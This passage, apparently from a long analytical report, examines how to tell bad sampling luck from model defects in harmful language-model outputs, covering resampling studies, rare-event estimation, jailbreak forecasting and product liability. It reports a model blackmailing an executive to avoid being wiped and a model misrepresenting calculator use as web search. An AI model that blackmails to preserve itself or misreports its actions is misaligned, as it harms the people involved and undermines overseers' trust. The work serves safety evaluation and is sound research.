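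Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on the outcomes, although they appeared in many of these runs and make self-preservation look like the motive. When such statements were absent, the outcomes hardly changed. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points for an outcome with a probability near one half. Adding statements about self-preservation also made almost no difference. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

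Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation drives the models. They note that the written reasoning may not match the computation inside the model. Another reason for caution is that the model had already read about the wipe in the emails, so a sentence that repeats the threat may have little effect even if the threat itself leads to blackmail. Testing that would require removing the threat from the emails and resampling the whole episode.

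### Edits written by hand

A quicker way to test a sentence's effect is to write a replacement and let the model continue, but Macar and colleagues found that this can give very different results from resampling. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models or other runs barely changed the rate of blackmail. They then had the model propose sentences at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

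One explanation is that a handwritten sentence may not fit the surrounding text. When the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model in one run kept discussing the executive's keycard. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after them in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. But the model changed its plan about equally often, after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of its own, so poor fit explains only part of the gap. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation.

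Only alternatives that the sampler might have picked from the model's own distribution show what a draw contributed. A handwritten sentence usually has almost no probability under the model, so it has almost no weight in the average. Handwritten sentences are useful for testing what happens when somebody else puts words into the model's reply.

### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same thing again a few lines later. Suppose a model plans blackmail in its tenth sentence. If an investigator resamples that sentence and the model makes the same plan in its fifteenth, the rate of blackmail will stay about the same, even if the blackmail depends on the plan.

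Macar and colleagues repeat the resampling to deal with this. If a similar sentence appears later, they resample from that point, and they count the rounds needed before the content stops returning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. The researchers then compared the original outcomes with those of runs in which the content never returned. By this measure, planning sentences clearly stood out as important, whereas all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important after a single round of resampling.

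The comparison selects runs by what happened later, which may exaggerate the importance of planning sentences. A run that moves away from blackmail for some other reason is less likely to include a blackmail plan, so it is more likely to be among the runs without one. The self-preservation result is harder to explain this way, since blackmail remained about as common without self-preservation statements.

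### Harm without a decisive draw

In some replies no draw stands out. For example, the harm probability might rise from 0.001 to 1 over 200 draws, growing by about 3.5% of its current value each time. The largest increase at any one draw is then 0.034, at the last draw. Every token could have had a probability of nearly 97%, even though the reply as a whole had a probability of only about 0.001 ($0.966^{200}$).

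Resampling 100 times before and after each token would not reveal such a pattern, because the standard error of the difference can be as large as 7 percentage points. The investigator would do better to compare points further apart. The rise in harm probability from 0.18 to 1 over the last 50 draws is easy to detect, although the finding would then be about a passage instead of a word.

Macar and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they chose a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the run's first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually grew gradually,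 without a jump at any one sentence. The model also used the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less when it had seen a hint.

Some of that growth would appear even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning, because the researchers selected runs that ended with the hinted answer. The gradual growth is still evidence against a single decisive sentence, which would have produced a jump.

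### When a word was bad luck

In the running example, the model was very unlikely to pick "Sure" and would otherwise have refused, so it is fair to say that it happened to pick the word.

The same description is misleading when the word was the model's most likely choice. In a physics question from Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 began a number with "9", which led to the wrong answer. It had given "9" a probability of 54% and the digit that led to the right answer 29%. "Mia" was also the most likely token at its point in the text, so greedy decoding would produce the wrong actress every time. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three school mathematics problems that a small Llama model got wrong under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The wrong turns came at a comma, a full stop and the word "The", so they look like accidents. The three cases are illustrations,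 and the paper doesn't measure how common such errors are.

A word can also be a sign of an outcome that earlier text had already settled. When Macar and colleagues studied how a model screens job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time. It had almost no effect on the decision, because the reasoning before it had already led to rejection. Blaming a word for a harmful output is similarly misleading if the probability of harm was already 0.95 before the sampler drew that word, or if the model would have returned to the same plan after drawing a different one.

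An investigator can avoid these mistakes by reporting the word's probability and the chance of harm before and after it was drawn. For the reply that went through "Well", "sure" and "First", the investigator could write that the chance of harm was 0.4% until the sampler drew "sure", which had a 1% probability at that point, and 40% afterwards.

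## What one improbable harmful output shows about the model

An investigator who has found the draw that turned a reply harmful still doesn't know whether the model is at fault. The reply could be a very rare output from a sound model or a regular one from a defective model. Suppose that a sound model gives harmful help with a certain request once in a million replies and a defective one gives it once in a hundred. In the running example, these rates would correspond to score gaps between "Sorry" and "Sure" of about 13.8 and 4.6, compared with the gap of 6 used so far. Whether either rate is tolerable is a separate question. Suppose also that, before a harmful reply turns up, the developer puts the chance of a defect at 1%, based on experience with similar models.

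### A rare chance or a false hypothesis

When something happens that a theory makes very improbable, the statistician R. A. Fisher wrote, "Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred, or the theory ... is not true." Here, either a one-in-a-million event has occurred or the model isn't sound, and the small probability alone does not establish which.

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, Sober accepts Fisher's statement but denies that it amounts to evidence against the theory. If a theory implies that something will not happen, and it happens, the theory is false. This argument, called modus tollens, is no longer valid when "will not" becomes "probably will not". The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal deck of cards is only 1 in 52, but drawing it is no reason to think the deck is abnormal. The argument remains invalid even when the probability is much smaller.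 Every possible sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses has a probability of $(1/2)^{1000}$, and tossing the coin a thousand times always produces one of them.

An output's improbability is not enough to show that the model has a defect. If a model writes a 200-token refusal and gives each token a probability of 80%, the probability of that exact refusal is $0.8^{200}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. This is far smaller than one in a million, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

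Sober shows what is missing with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A servant fetches one of two urns, one with 2% white balls and the other with 0.0001%, and the first ball drawn from it is white. That draw was improbable even if the servant brought the 2% urn, yet it is strong evidence that he did. Similarly, even the defective model refuses 99 times out of 100, so the harmful reply was improbable either way, but it was 10,000 times more probable if the model is defective.

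The general principle is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in the 1960s. Evidence $E$ favours hypothesis $H_1$ over $H_2$ if and only if

$$P(E \mid H_1) > P(E \mid H_2).$$

Hacking and Royall also use the ratio of the two probabilities to measure how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. In the example, the ratio is $0.01/0.000001 = 10{,}000$. On this view, an observation is evidence for or against a hypothesis only relative to another hypothesis. If the only alternative to the sound model were a model that never complied, the same harmful reply would prove that the model was the sound one.

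Some statisticians view the argument that Sober rejects more favorably. Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, disputes the claim that modus tollens loses its force when it becomes probabilistic. Fisher's reasoning often leads to the right answer because there is often a plausible alternative that makes the result less surprising. But someone has to name that alternative and judge how plausible it was before the result, and Fisher's statement leaves out both steps.

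The law of likelihood doesn't tell anyone what to believe. For that, an investigator also needs the chance of a defect before the harmful reply appeared. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10{,}000 \approx 101.$$

Odds of 101 to 1 mean a 99% chance that the model is defective. The answer depends heavily on the starting point.

| Chance of a defect beforehand | Chance after one harmful reply in a randomly chosen run |
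|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1% |

If such defects are as rare as one model in a million, bad luck remains the better explanation, but few developers could justify confidence that they are that rare. Investigators of a real case would also consider more than two hypotheses, including a faulty sampler and models with harm probabilities between the two extremes.

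### How the case came to notice

The figure of 99% assumes that the investigator chose the run without regard to how it ended, as in a random audit. Most incidents come to notice because they are harmful. Suppose that five million people sent the same request, and all the developer knows is that at least one of them received a harmful reply. For a sound model, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{5{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.993.$$

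The probability of seeing at least one harmful output is practically 1 for a defective model and almost as high for a model without the defect. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.007, so seeing one leaves the chance of a defect near 1%.

The developer may read the same harmful text in an audited run and in a run that a user posted online. If the audited run had gone well, the developer would have read a refusal, but if the posted run had gone well, the developer would have read somebody else's harmful reply instead. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way the posted run reached the developer made it likely to be harmful whatever the model was like.

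Ignoring selection is a mistake, and so is using the number of requests to excuse a harmful output that was not selected from among them. In 1987 Hacking described a version of the second mistake as the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler walks into a room, sees a pair of dice land on double six and concludes that the players must have been rolling for a long time. But earlier rolls have no effect on the chance of a double six on this one. Hacking was criticizing the argument that a long series of earlier universes would explain why ours is suited to life.

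A developer would make a related mistake by dismissing a harmful reply found in a random audit on the grounds that one was bound to occur among millions of requests. A sound model would still have had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing it in the run that the auditor picked. John Leslie and other critics of Hacking replied that the case is different if the observer could only have seen a success. If the players call the gambler in only when they roll a double six, he is right to suspect that there were many rolls. Similarly, the number of requests matters when a reply reaches the developer only because it was harmful.

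A harmful reply is stronger evidence of a defective model for the user who received it than for the public reading about it in a newspaper. If 100 products receive five million requests each, and 99 use sound models while one uses a defective model, the sound models might harm about five users each, or 495 in all, and the defective one about 50,000. About 99% of harmed users were then using the defective model, so a user, Ann, who sends one request and gets a harmful reply is right to suspect a defect. But if a newspaper prints one harmful reply from each product that has any, about 99% of its stories will concern sound models. If Ann learns that the newspaper picked her reply at random from all her product's harmful replies, her estimate of the chance that the model is defective should fall to about 1%, because her reply was much less likely to be picked if 50,000 others were available.

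The most useful fact is how many people were harmed, and knowing that somebody was harmed doesn't establish it. A sound model would produce about five harmful replies in five million and a defective one about 50,000, so a rough count would show which model the developer has. Reports can substitute for a count if the developer knows how often people report harm. If one harmed user in a thousand reports it, a defective model would lead to about 50 reports and a sound one probably to none. A single report fits neither hypothesis well. It fits best with a harm probability of one in 5,000, at which the model would harm about 1,000 users and the developer could expect one report.

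The argument so far assumes that all requests are the same. Sober discusses a rule from the biologist Richard Dawkins, under which a theory of the origin of life may assume an event with a probability as low as one in $N$, where $N$ is the number of suitable planets. Sober objects that the frequency of life across all planets gives only the average probability, and that a particular planet may have a higher or lower one. The probability of harm can likewise vary between prompts. Suppose 500 of the five million requests use a wording with a harm probability of 1%, and the rest have a harm probability of one in ten million. The average is close to one in a million, as for the sound model, but about ten out of eleven harmful replies come from the bad wording. A large number of requests is therefore a weaker excuse when the requests differ, and the developer needs to rerun the prompt that caused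 the harm to estimate its own harm probability.

### How much clean reruns prove

Reruns avoid the selection effect as long as the investigator counts every result. If the chance of a defect is 1% after taking into account a harmful reply that someone posted online, it rises to 99% if the first rerun is also harmful. Usually the rerun produces a refusal, and the investigator has to decide how many refusals are enough.

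If the harm probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: after $n$ clean runs, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred clean runs give a limit of 1%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million.

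The reasoning behind the 95% limit has the same form as Fisher's disjunction: either the rate is below the limit, or the investigator has seen a result that would occur less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. 300 clean runs also give little reason to favour a rate of one in a million over one in 10,000, since even the higher rate would produce them 97% of the time.

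The effect on the chance of a defect depends on what came before.

| | Posted online because it was harmful | Found in a random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reruns | 1% | 99% |
| After 20 clean reruns | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| After 300 clean reruns | 0.05% | 83% |
| After 1,000 clean reruns | Below 0.0001% | 0.4% |

In the audited case, the harmful reply multiplied the odds of a defect by 10,000, while each clean rerun multiplies them by only 0.99. It would therefore take about 920 clean reruns to bring the probability of a defect back to 1%. A developer who closes the case after twenty straight refusals has almost no evidence against a defect.

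### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Large experiments show how many harmful replies such brief checks can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without trying to trick them into complying. For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it would help someone with bad intentions, and the researchers counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

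| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of these models, many plainly harmful requests will produce a harmful reply if sampled enough times, so one such reply is not a sign of an unusual fault. A test like Larsen's, with five seeds per temperature, is too small to measure rates this low. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more of them by 1,000 samples per request.

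The right-hand column counts the requests that can lead to harm, but it doesn't measure how often they do. One harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a rate from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, and none in 10,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.0003. If someone generated 10,000 replies and published only the harmful one, the output would be real, but readers who took it for an ordinary run would greatly overestimate the probability of harm.

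In a footnote, Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day with a harm probability of one in a million each, and multiply the two numbers to get a probability of 1 for at least one harmful output. The product is the expected number of harmful outputs, which is indeed one. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Multiplying the probability that an output is harmful by the number of outputs gives a good approximation of the chance of at least one harmful output only when the result is far below 1. If the result is 1 for a day's outputs, the model would produce no harmful outputs on 37% of days and more than one on 26%. Over a week, the chance of at least one is 99.9%.

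### Measuring a rare event by making it common

Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, and it isn't enough to measure rates near one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. The researcher samples from an altered model that produces the event more often, then weights each sample to correct for the alteration. The weight is the reply's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one.

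In the running example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.00247. If an altered model gives it a probability of 0.5, about 50 of 100 replies will open with "Sure", each with a weight of $0.00247/0.5 = 0.00494$. Adding up the weights and dividing by 100 gives 0.00247, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Ordinary sampling would need about 40,000 replies to be as precise.

The method is harder to apply to long replies because the weight is a product over every token, so small differences between the two models multiply into large ones. The altered model also has to produce every kind of harmful reply that the real one can. If it almost never writes one kind, most estimates will be too low, and the samples will not show that anything is wrong.

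In the experiment, 1,000 weighted samples usually gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often flattery and invented facts appeared in two models' answers to innocent but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

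The benchmark is uncertain at low rates. If ten replies in 10,000 are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.00048 to 0.0018. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 0.00018.) The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful replies among the 10,000 ordinary ones. It therefore supports the method for rates that ordinary sampling can detect with difficulty, but the method remains largely untested for the much smaller rates it also estimates.

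### The same question in other words

A method that needed less compute let the researchers test how much the probability of a harmful answer depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For many requests, this probability changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.00000093 for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.19 for a question about how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

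These two numbers are close to those of a sound model and a very defective one, but they come from the same model answering nearly the same question. "Sound" and "defective" therefore describe a model with a particular prompt. A hundred harmless responses to a paraphrase would be weak evidence about how the model responds to the original request.

The contrast is partly due to selection, because the second figure is the highest of 25 estimates. Angell and colleagues checked the rewordings with the highest estimates by ordinary sampling, and these produced harmful replies sooner, at rates in line with the estimates. Nobody has checked the lower figure this way. At a rate near one in a million, 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies would almost certainly include no harmful ones.

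### Forecasting the worst prompt among millions

Because prompts differ so much, a developer also needs to know how likely the worst ones are to produce harmful output. Anthropic describes a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases from a small test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then examine how the highest probabilities grow as they add more prompts.

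They assume that the probability $Q(n)$ exceeded by only one prompt in $n$ follows a power law on a logarithmic scale,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and choose the constants $C$ and $k$ to fit the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. For one prompt in 10,000, the predicted level is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.002. For one in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 0.017. A test of 1,000 prompts in which harm never exceeded one in 1,000 could therefore give warning of a prompt that leads to harm once in 60 replies.

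To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the results for between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. These were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results.

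Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions, which is easy to calculate from the token probabilities but misses every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

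The forecasts extend at most a thousandfold beyond the test and depend on future questions resembling the test questions, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail. Angell and colleagues' forecasts have a similar limitation. Using estimates for 30% of their reworded requests, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted how high the harm probability would go in the other 70%. But they split the requests randomly, so rewordings of the same original request probably appeared in both groups, which would have made the prediction easier.

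### What is missing for the most capable models

Later research has estimated much smaller probabilities, though not yet for harmful replies from leading models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared the results with independent reference values. Its version of importance sampling trains the altered model and needs no initial examples of the rare event. For events rarer than one in ten million with GPT-2 Small, estimates using 128 samples each came within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated trials, on average.

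This is the best evidence so far that such small probabilities are measurable at all. But the events were artificial, with probabilities the researchers could verify, and the models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues explain that they couldn't use larger models because checking the spread of hundreds of estimates took so much sampling.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, cover two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above some length, one in ten of those produces a much longer reply, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the extreme reply has a probability of one in 1,000. Estimating each stage takes far fewer runs than waiting for the extreme case, and as few as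 200 in total could be enough. But in these two models they measured excessive length, not dangerous help. They also used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the choice of prompt. The prompts were drawn from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI has measured rates of misbehaviour in conditions close to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a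 search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also generates one reply per conversation, so it estimates an average over many prompts and can't show whether a particular prompt has a harm probability of one in a million or one in a hundred.

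After an incident with a leading model, an investigator would most like to know the chance that the model would give harmful help with that exact prompt at its normal settings. None of these studies gives that figure. Outsiders can resample the prompt if the company lets them, but they would need about three million replies, all of them harmless, to support an upper limit of one in a million. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use requires the model's weights, which only the developer has. They did not test the method on reasoning models or conversations of more than one turn, although they explain how to extend it to both.

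### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Nobody can read three million replies, so another language model has to classify them as harmful or harmless. Suppose this judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. If a sound model produces one harmful reply in a million, the judge will flag about 1,001 replies per million, and the measured rate will be about a thousand times the true one. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help unless somebody knows the judge's false-alarm rate to within about one in a million, and measuring it that precisely would require people to check about a billion replies by hand.

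False alarms also weaken the inference from a single case. If a random audit turns up a reply that the judge has flagged and nobody has read, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001}{0.000001 + 0.001} \approx 11$$

where it was 10,000 for a confirmed harmful reply. The chance of a defect rises from 1% to only about 10%, because a sound model would also produce flagged replies fairly often.

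Judge errors probably don't explain most of Angell and colleagues' results. For Olmo-3-7B, fewer than one request in five had any flagged replies among 10,000. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about two of that model's replies in 100,000. At the same error rate, at most 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B would have a wrongly flagged reply, but 74% had a flagged reply. The judge may make more mistakes with one model than another, though, and two errors in 100,000 would still be twenty times the sound model's probability of harm.

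Importance sampling is especially sensitive to such errors. In the running example with the altered model, a reply that opens with "Sure" has a weight of 0.00494, while one that opens with "Sorry" has a weight of about 2, because the altered model refuses less often than the real one. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 samples, the estimate rises from 0.00247 to about 0.0225, roughly nine times as high. For a model with a true rate of one in a million, the same mistake would make the estimate about 20,000 times too high.

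People can remove most false alarms by reading every reply the judge flags, which is practical for a thousand flagged replies. Misses usually distort the estimate less, since a judge that misses half of the harmful replies only halves the measured rate. But if the judge never flags a certain kind of harm, such as dangerous instructions that look like harmless computer code, the measured rate for that kind will be zero however many times the investigator reruns the prompt.

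## When a small chance of harm counts as a defect

Even when nobody disputes the developer's measurement of a model's harm probability, people can disagree about whether the model is defective. A defect can't mean any chance of harm above zero, because every model that samples without a cutoff would then be defective. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making developers of language-model applications accountable, cites a similar result about false statements. A model whose probabilities match its training data must make up facts at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that data. Testing also couldn't confirm a zero chance of harm, because there are too many prompts to try. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) puts the number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at about $10^{640{,}000}$.

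Some rate above zero therefore has to be acceptable. Suppose the model in the running example writes 10 million replies a day, one request in 1,000 is the harmful one, and company policy allows 10 harmful replies per million. With a harm probability of 0.00247, the 10,000 harmful requests lead to about 25 harmful replies a day, or 2.5 per million replies. Suppose one of those replies leads to an injury.

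### Two arguments about one reply

The company can argue that the injury was bad luck:

1. The rate of harmful replies was within what the company tolerates.
2. The sampler worked as designed.
3. A product is defective only if it departs from its design.

The injured person can argue that the product was defective:

1. At this volume, harm to somebody was nearly certain.
2. The company chose the token probabilities and the sampling settings.
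3. The company could have prevented the harm for less than the harm cost.

The company's claim about its rate is true only because most of its traffic is harmless. The rate is 2.5 per million across all replies, but one in 404 when someone sends the harmful request. If the number of harmless requests doubled, the rate per reply would halve, and the service would still send 25 harmful replies a day. The company also set the ceiling without giving the people at risk a say, and its limit of one in 100,000 would permit 100 harmful replies a day.

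The claim that the sampler worked is usually true too, apart from faults such as the dropped tokens described earlier. But it supports the injured person's case as much as the company's. If the sampler picked "Sure" exactly as often as the probabilities required, the design itself leads to 25 harmful replies a day.

### Departures from design

The bad-luck argument therefore depends on a definition of a defect that US law doesn't accept. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the categories in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It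 can also be defective because of inadequate warnings. A company that shows its sampler followed the design has answered only the claim of a manufacturing defect.

If each reply from a language model counts as a separate product, a low rate of harmful replies would not excuse any one of them. Suppose a bottling plant knows that one bottle in a million will leave with a crack. If a cracked bottle explodes, the maker is liable to the person it injures, however low the rate. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that courts adopted this rule partly because makers are better placed to test their products and can spread the losses through insurance or prices.

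Treating the model and its sampler as the product is more natural. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a manufacturing defect arises when the maker departs from the normal process, whereas a design defect affects every unit on the market. The normal process produced "Sure", and every user had the same weights and code. A sampler that wrongly drops the most likely token is closer to a manufacturing defect.

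The Texas Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007). A driver said that the drive shaft of his new pickup had come loose and made him crash, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not had to decide whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". The court held that a malfunction alone is generally not enough to prove a defect. A language model's "planned output" could be a set of probabilities, in which case one "Sure" in 404 is according to plan, or it could be a refusal, in which case every "Sure" is a deviation.

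Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that the Restatement's focus on the maker's intent leads to the second reading. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so a passenger can be hurt even though the airbag worked as intended. An AI developer usually intends a safety measure to achieve the safe outcome itself, such as filtering harmful content, so every failure departs from that intent, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adding safety measures. A company that argues that defects are departures from design may therefore lose under that definition.

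Geistfeld would ask instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Under this test, a harmful reply is not automatically a malfunction. But Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of US states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test for design defects, in favour of weighing a product's risks against its benefits. The test is also hard to apply when someone hurts a stranger with the model's help, because the stranger never used the product or saw a warning.

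### Who is harmed, and whether anyone is

The injured person is right that harm to somebody was nearly certain. The chance of a day with no harmful replies is less than one in 50 billion, and on 95% of days there will be between about 15 and 35. The random draws determine which requests get harmful help, and so who is hurt, but they have little effect on how many requests do. Bad luck can therefore explain why this person was injured instead of someone else, but not why the service produced harmful replies that day.

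*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false AI output is a foreseeable engineering risk because a deterministic mechanism can produce it. In the running example, the risk is foreseeable even without determinism. Anyone who knew the harm probability could have predicted that about 25 requests a day would draw "Sure", though not which ones.

Near-certainty of harm doesn't establish a defect, because almost anything that millions of people use, including stairs and bicycles, will injure some of them. Suppose 1,000 small companies each used the same model to handle a thousandth of a large company's traffic. Each would expect one harmful reply about every 40 days, and none could be nearly certain of causing harm on a given day. The model and the total harm would be the same, so high volume can't be what makes the model defective, though it does mean that the large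 company should expect some harm.

### Two developers and one injury

Luck has more effect on whether anyone is harmed when the expected number of injuries is small. Suppose two developers release identical models to equally large groups of users, and each model causes an average of 0.5 severe injuries a year. Each model has a 39% chance of causing at least one severe injury in the first year, and there is a 48% chance that only one of them does.

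Philosophers call such cases moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) begins with the Control Principle, the idea that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. Neither developer controlled the noise, so they should deserve the same blame, yet many people would blame the unlucky one more.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, he has little to blame himself for. If one does and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death, although his negligence was the same. Nagel observes that our judgments seem to multiply the person's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A faultless driver would feel terrible but would have no reason to reproach himself. By this formula, a developer whose model happens to produce a harmful output is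 to blame only if releasing the model was already a fault, and in that case a developer who released the same model without harm committed the same fault.

Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky person is responsible for more but is not more blameworthy. That fits the two developers well, since both have the same model to fix and only one has a victim to compensate. Bernard Williams used the example of a fictionalized Gauguin who leaves his family to paint, a choice we judge differently depending on whether he succeeds as an artist. A developer that releases a risky model for its benefits makes a similar gamble. Nagel accepts that outcomes can matter in this way, but he thinks some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right".

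Making only the unlucky developer pay can give both developers the right incentive, even if it may look unfair. If each injury costs $10 million in damages, both expect to pay $5 million a year, so before release they have the same reason to make their models safer.

### What a change would have cost

The company chose the temperature and the top-p threshold, and it shaped the token probabilities through training, though nobody there picked each one. A business that runs somebody else's open model may have chosen the settings itself. But developers of acceptable models make the same kinds of choices, so these choices show who could have acted, but not that they should have. The defect argument depends mainly on whether a cheaper remedy existed.

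Suppose the average harmful reply does $2,000 of damage, or about $49,000 a day in total. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would reduce harmful replies from about 25 to 2 a day and save about $46,000. But the change would affect all 10 million daily replies, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the value of the average reply by less than about half a cent.

A targeted remedy, such as Howard and colleagues' greedy check for refusals, is easier to justify. The check would make the model in the running example always refuse the harmful request, while replies that don't begin with a refusal would keep their usual temperature. If the check cost a hundredth of a cent per reply, the company would spend $1,000 a day to prevent $49,000 of damage. If the company knew about the check and didn't use it, it would be hard to call the harm it could have prevented bad luck.

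According to Sharkey, most US courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, but courts have not widely adopted the Restatement's stricter demand for a specific alternative design. The alternative must also have been available when the product was made. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this condition to false statements that damage someone's reputation, so that a model's design is not defective if no better design was available when the developer made the model.

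### Choosing a standard

The service passes or fails depending on the standard.

| Standard | Result for the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate per reply | 2.5 per million, within the company's ceiling | Harmless traffic lowers the rate |
| Maximum rate for any one prompt | One in 404 for the harmful request | Some untested prompt will exceed almost any limit |
| Expected harmful replies a day | 25 | A popular model looks worse than an unpopular one |
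| Severity-weighted risk | $49,000 a day | Estimates of damage may be unreliable |
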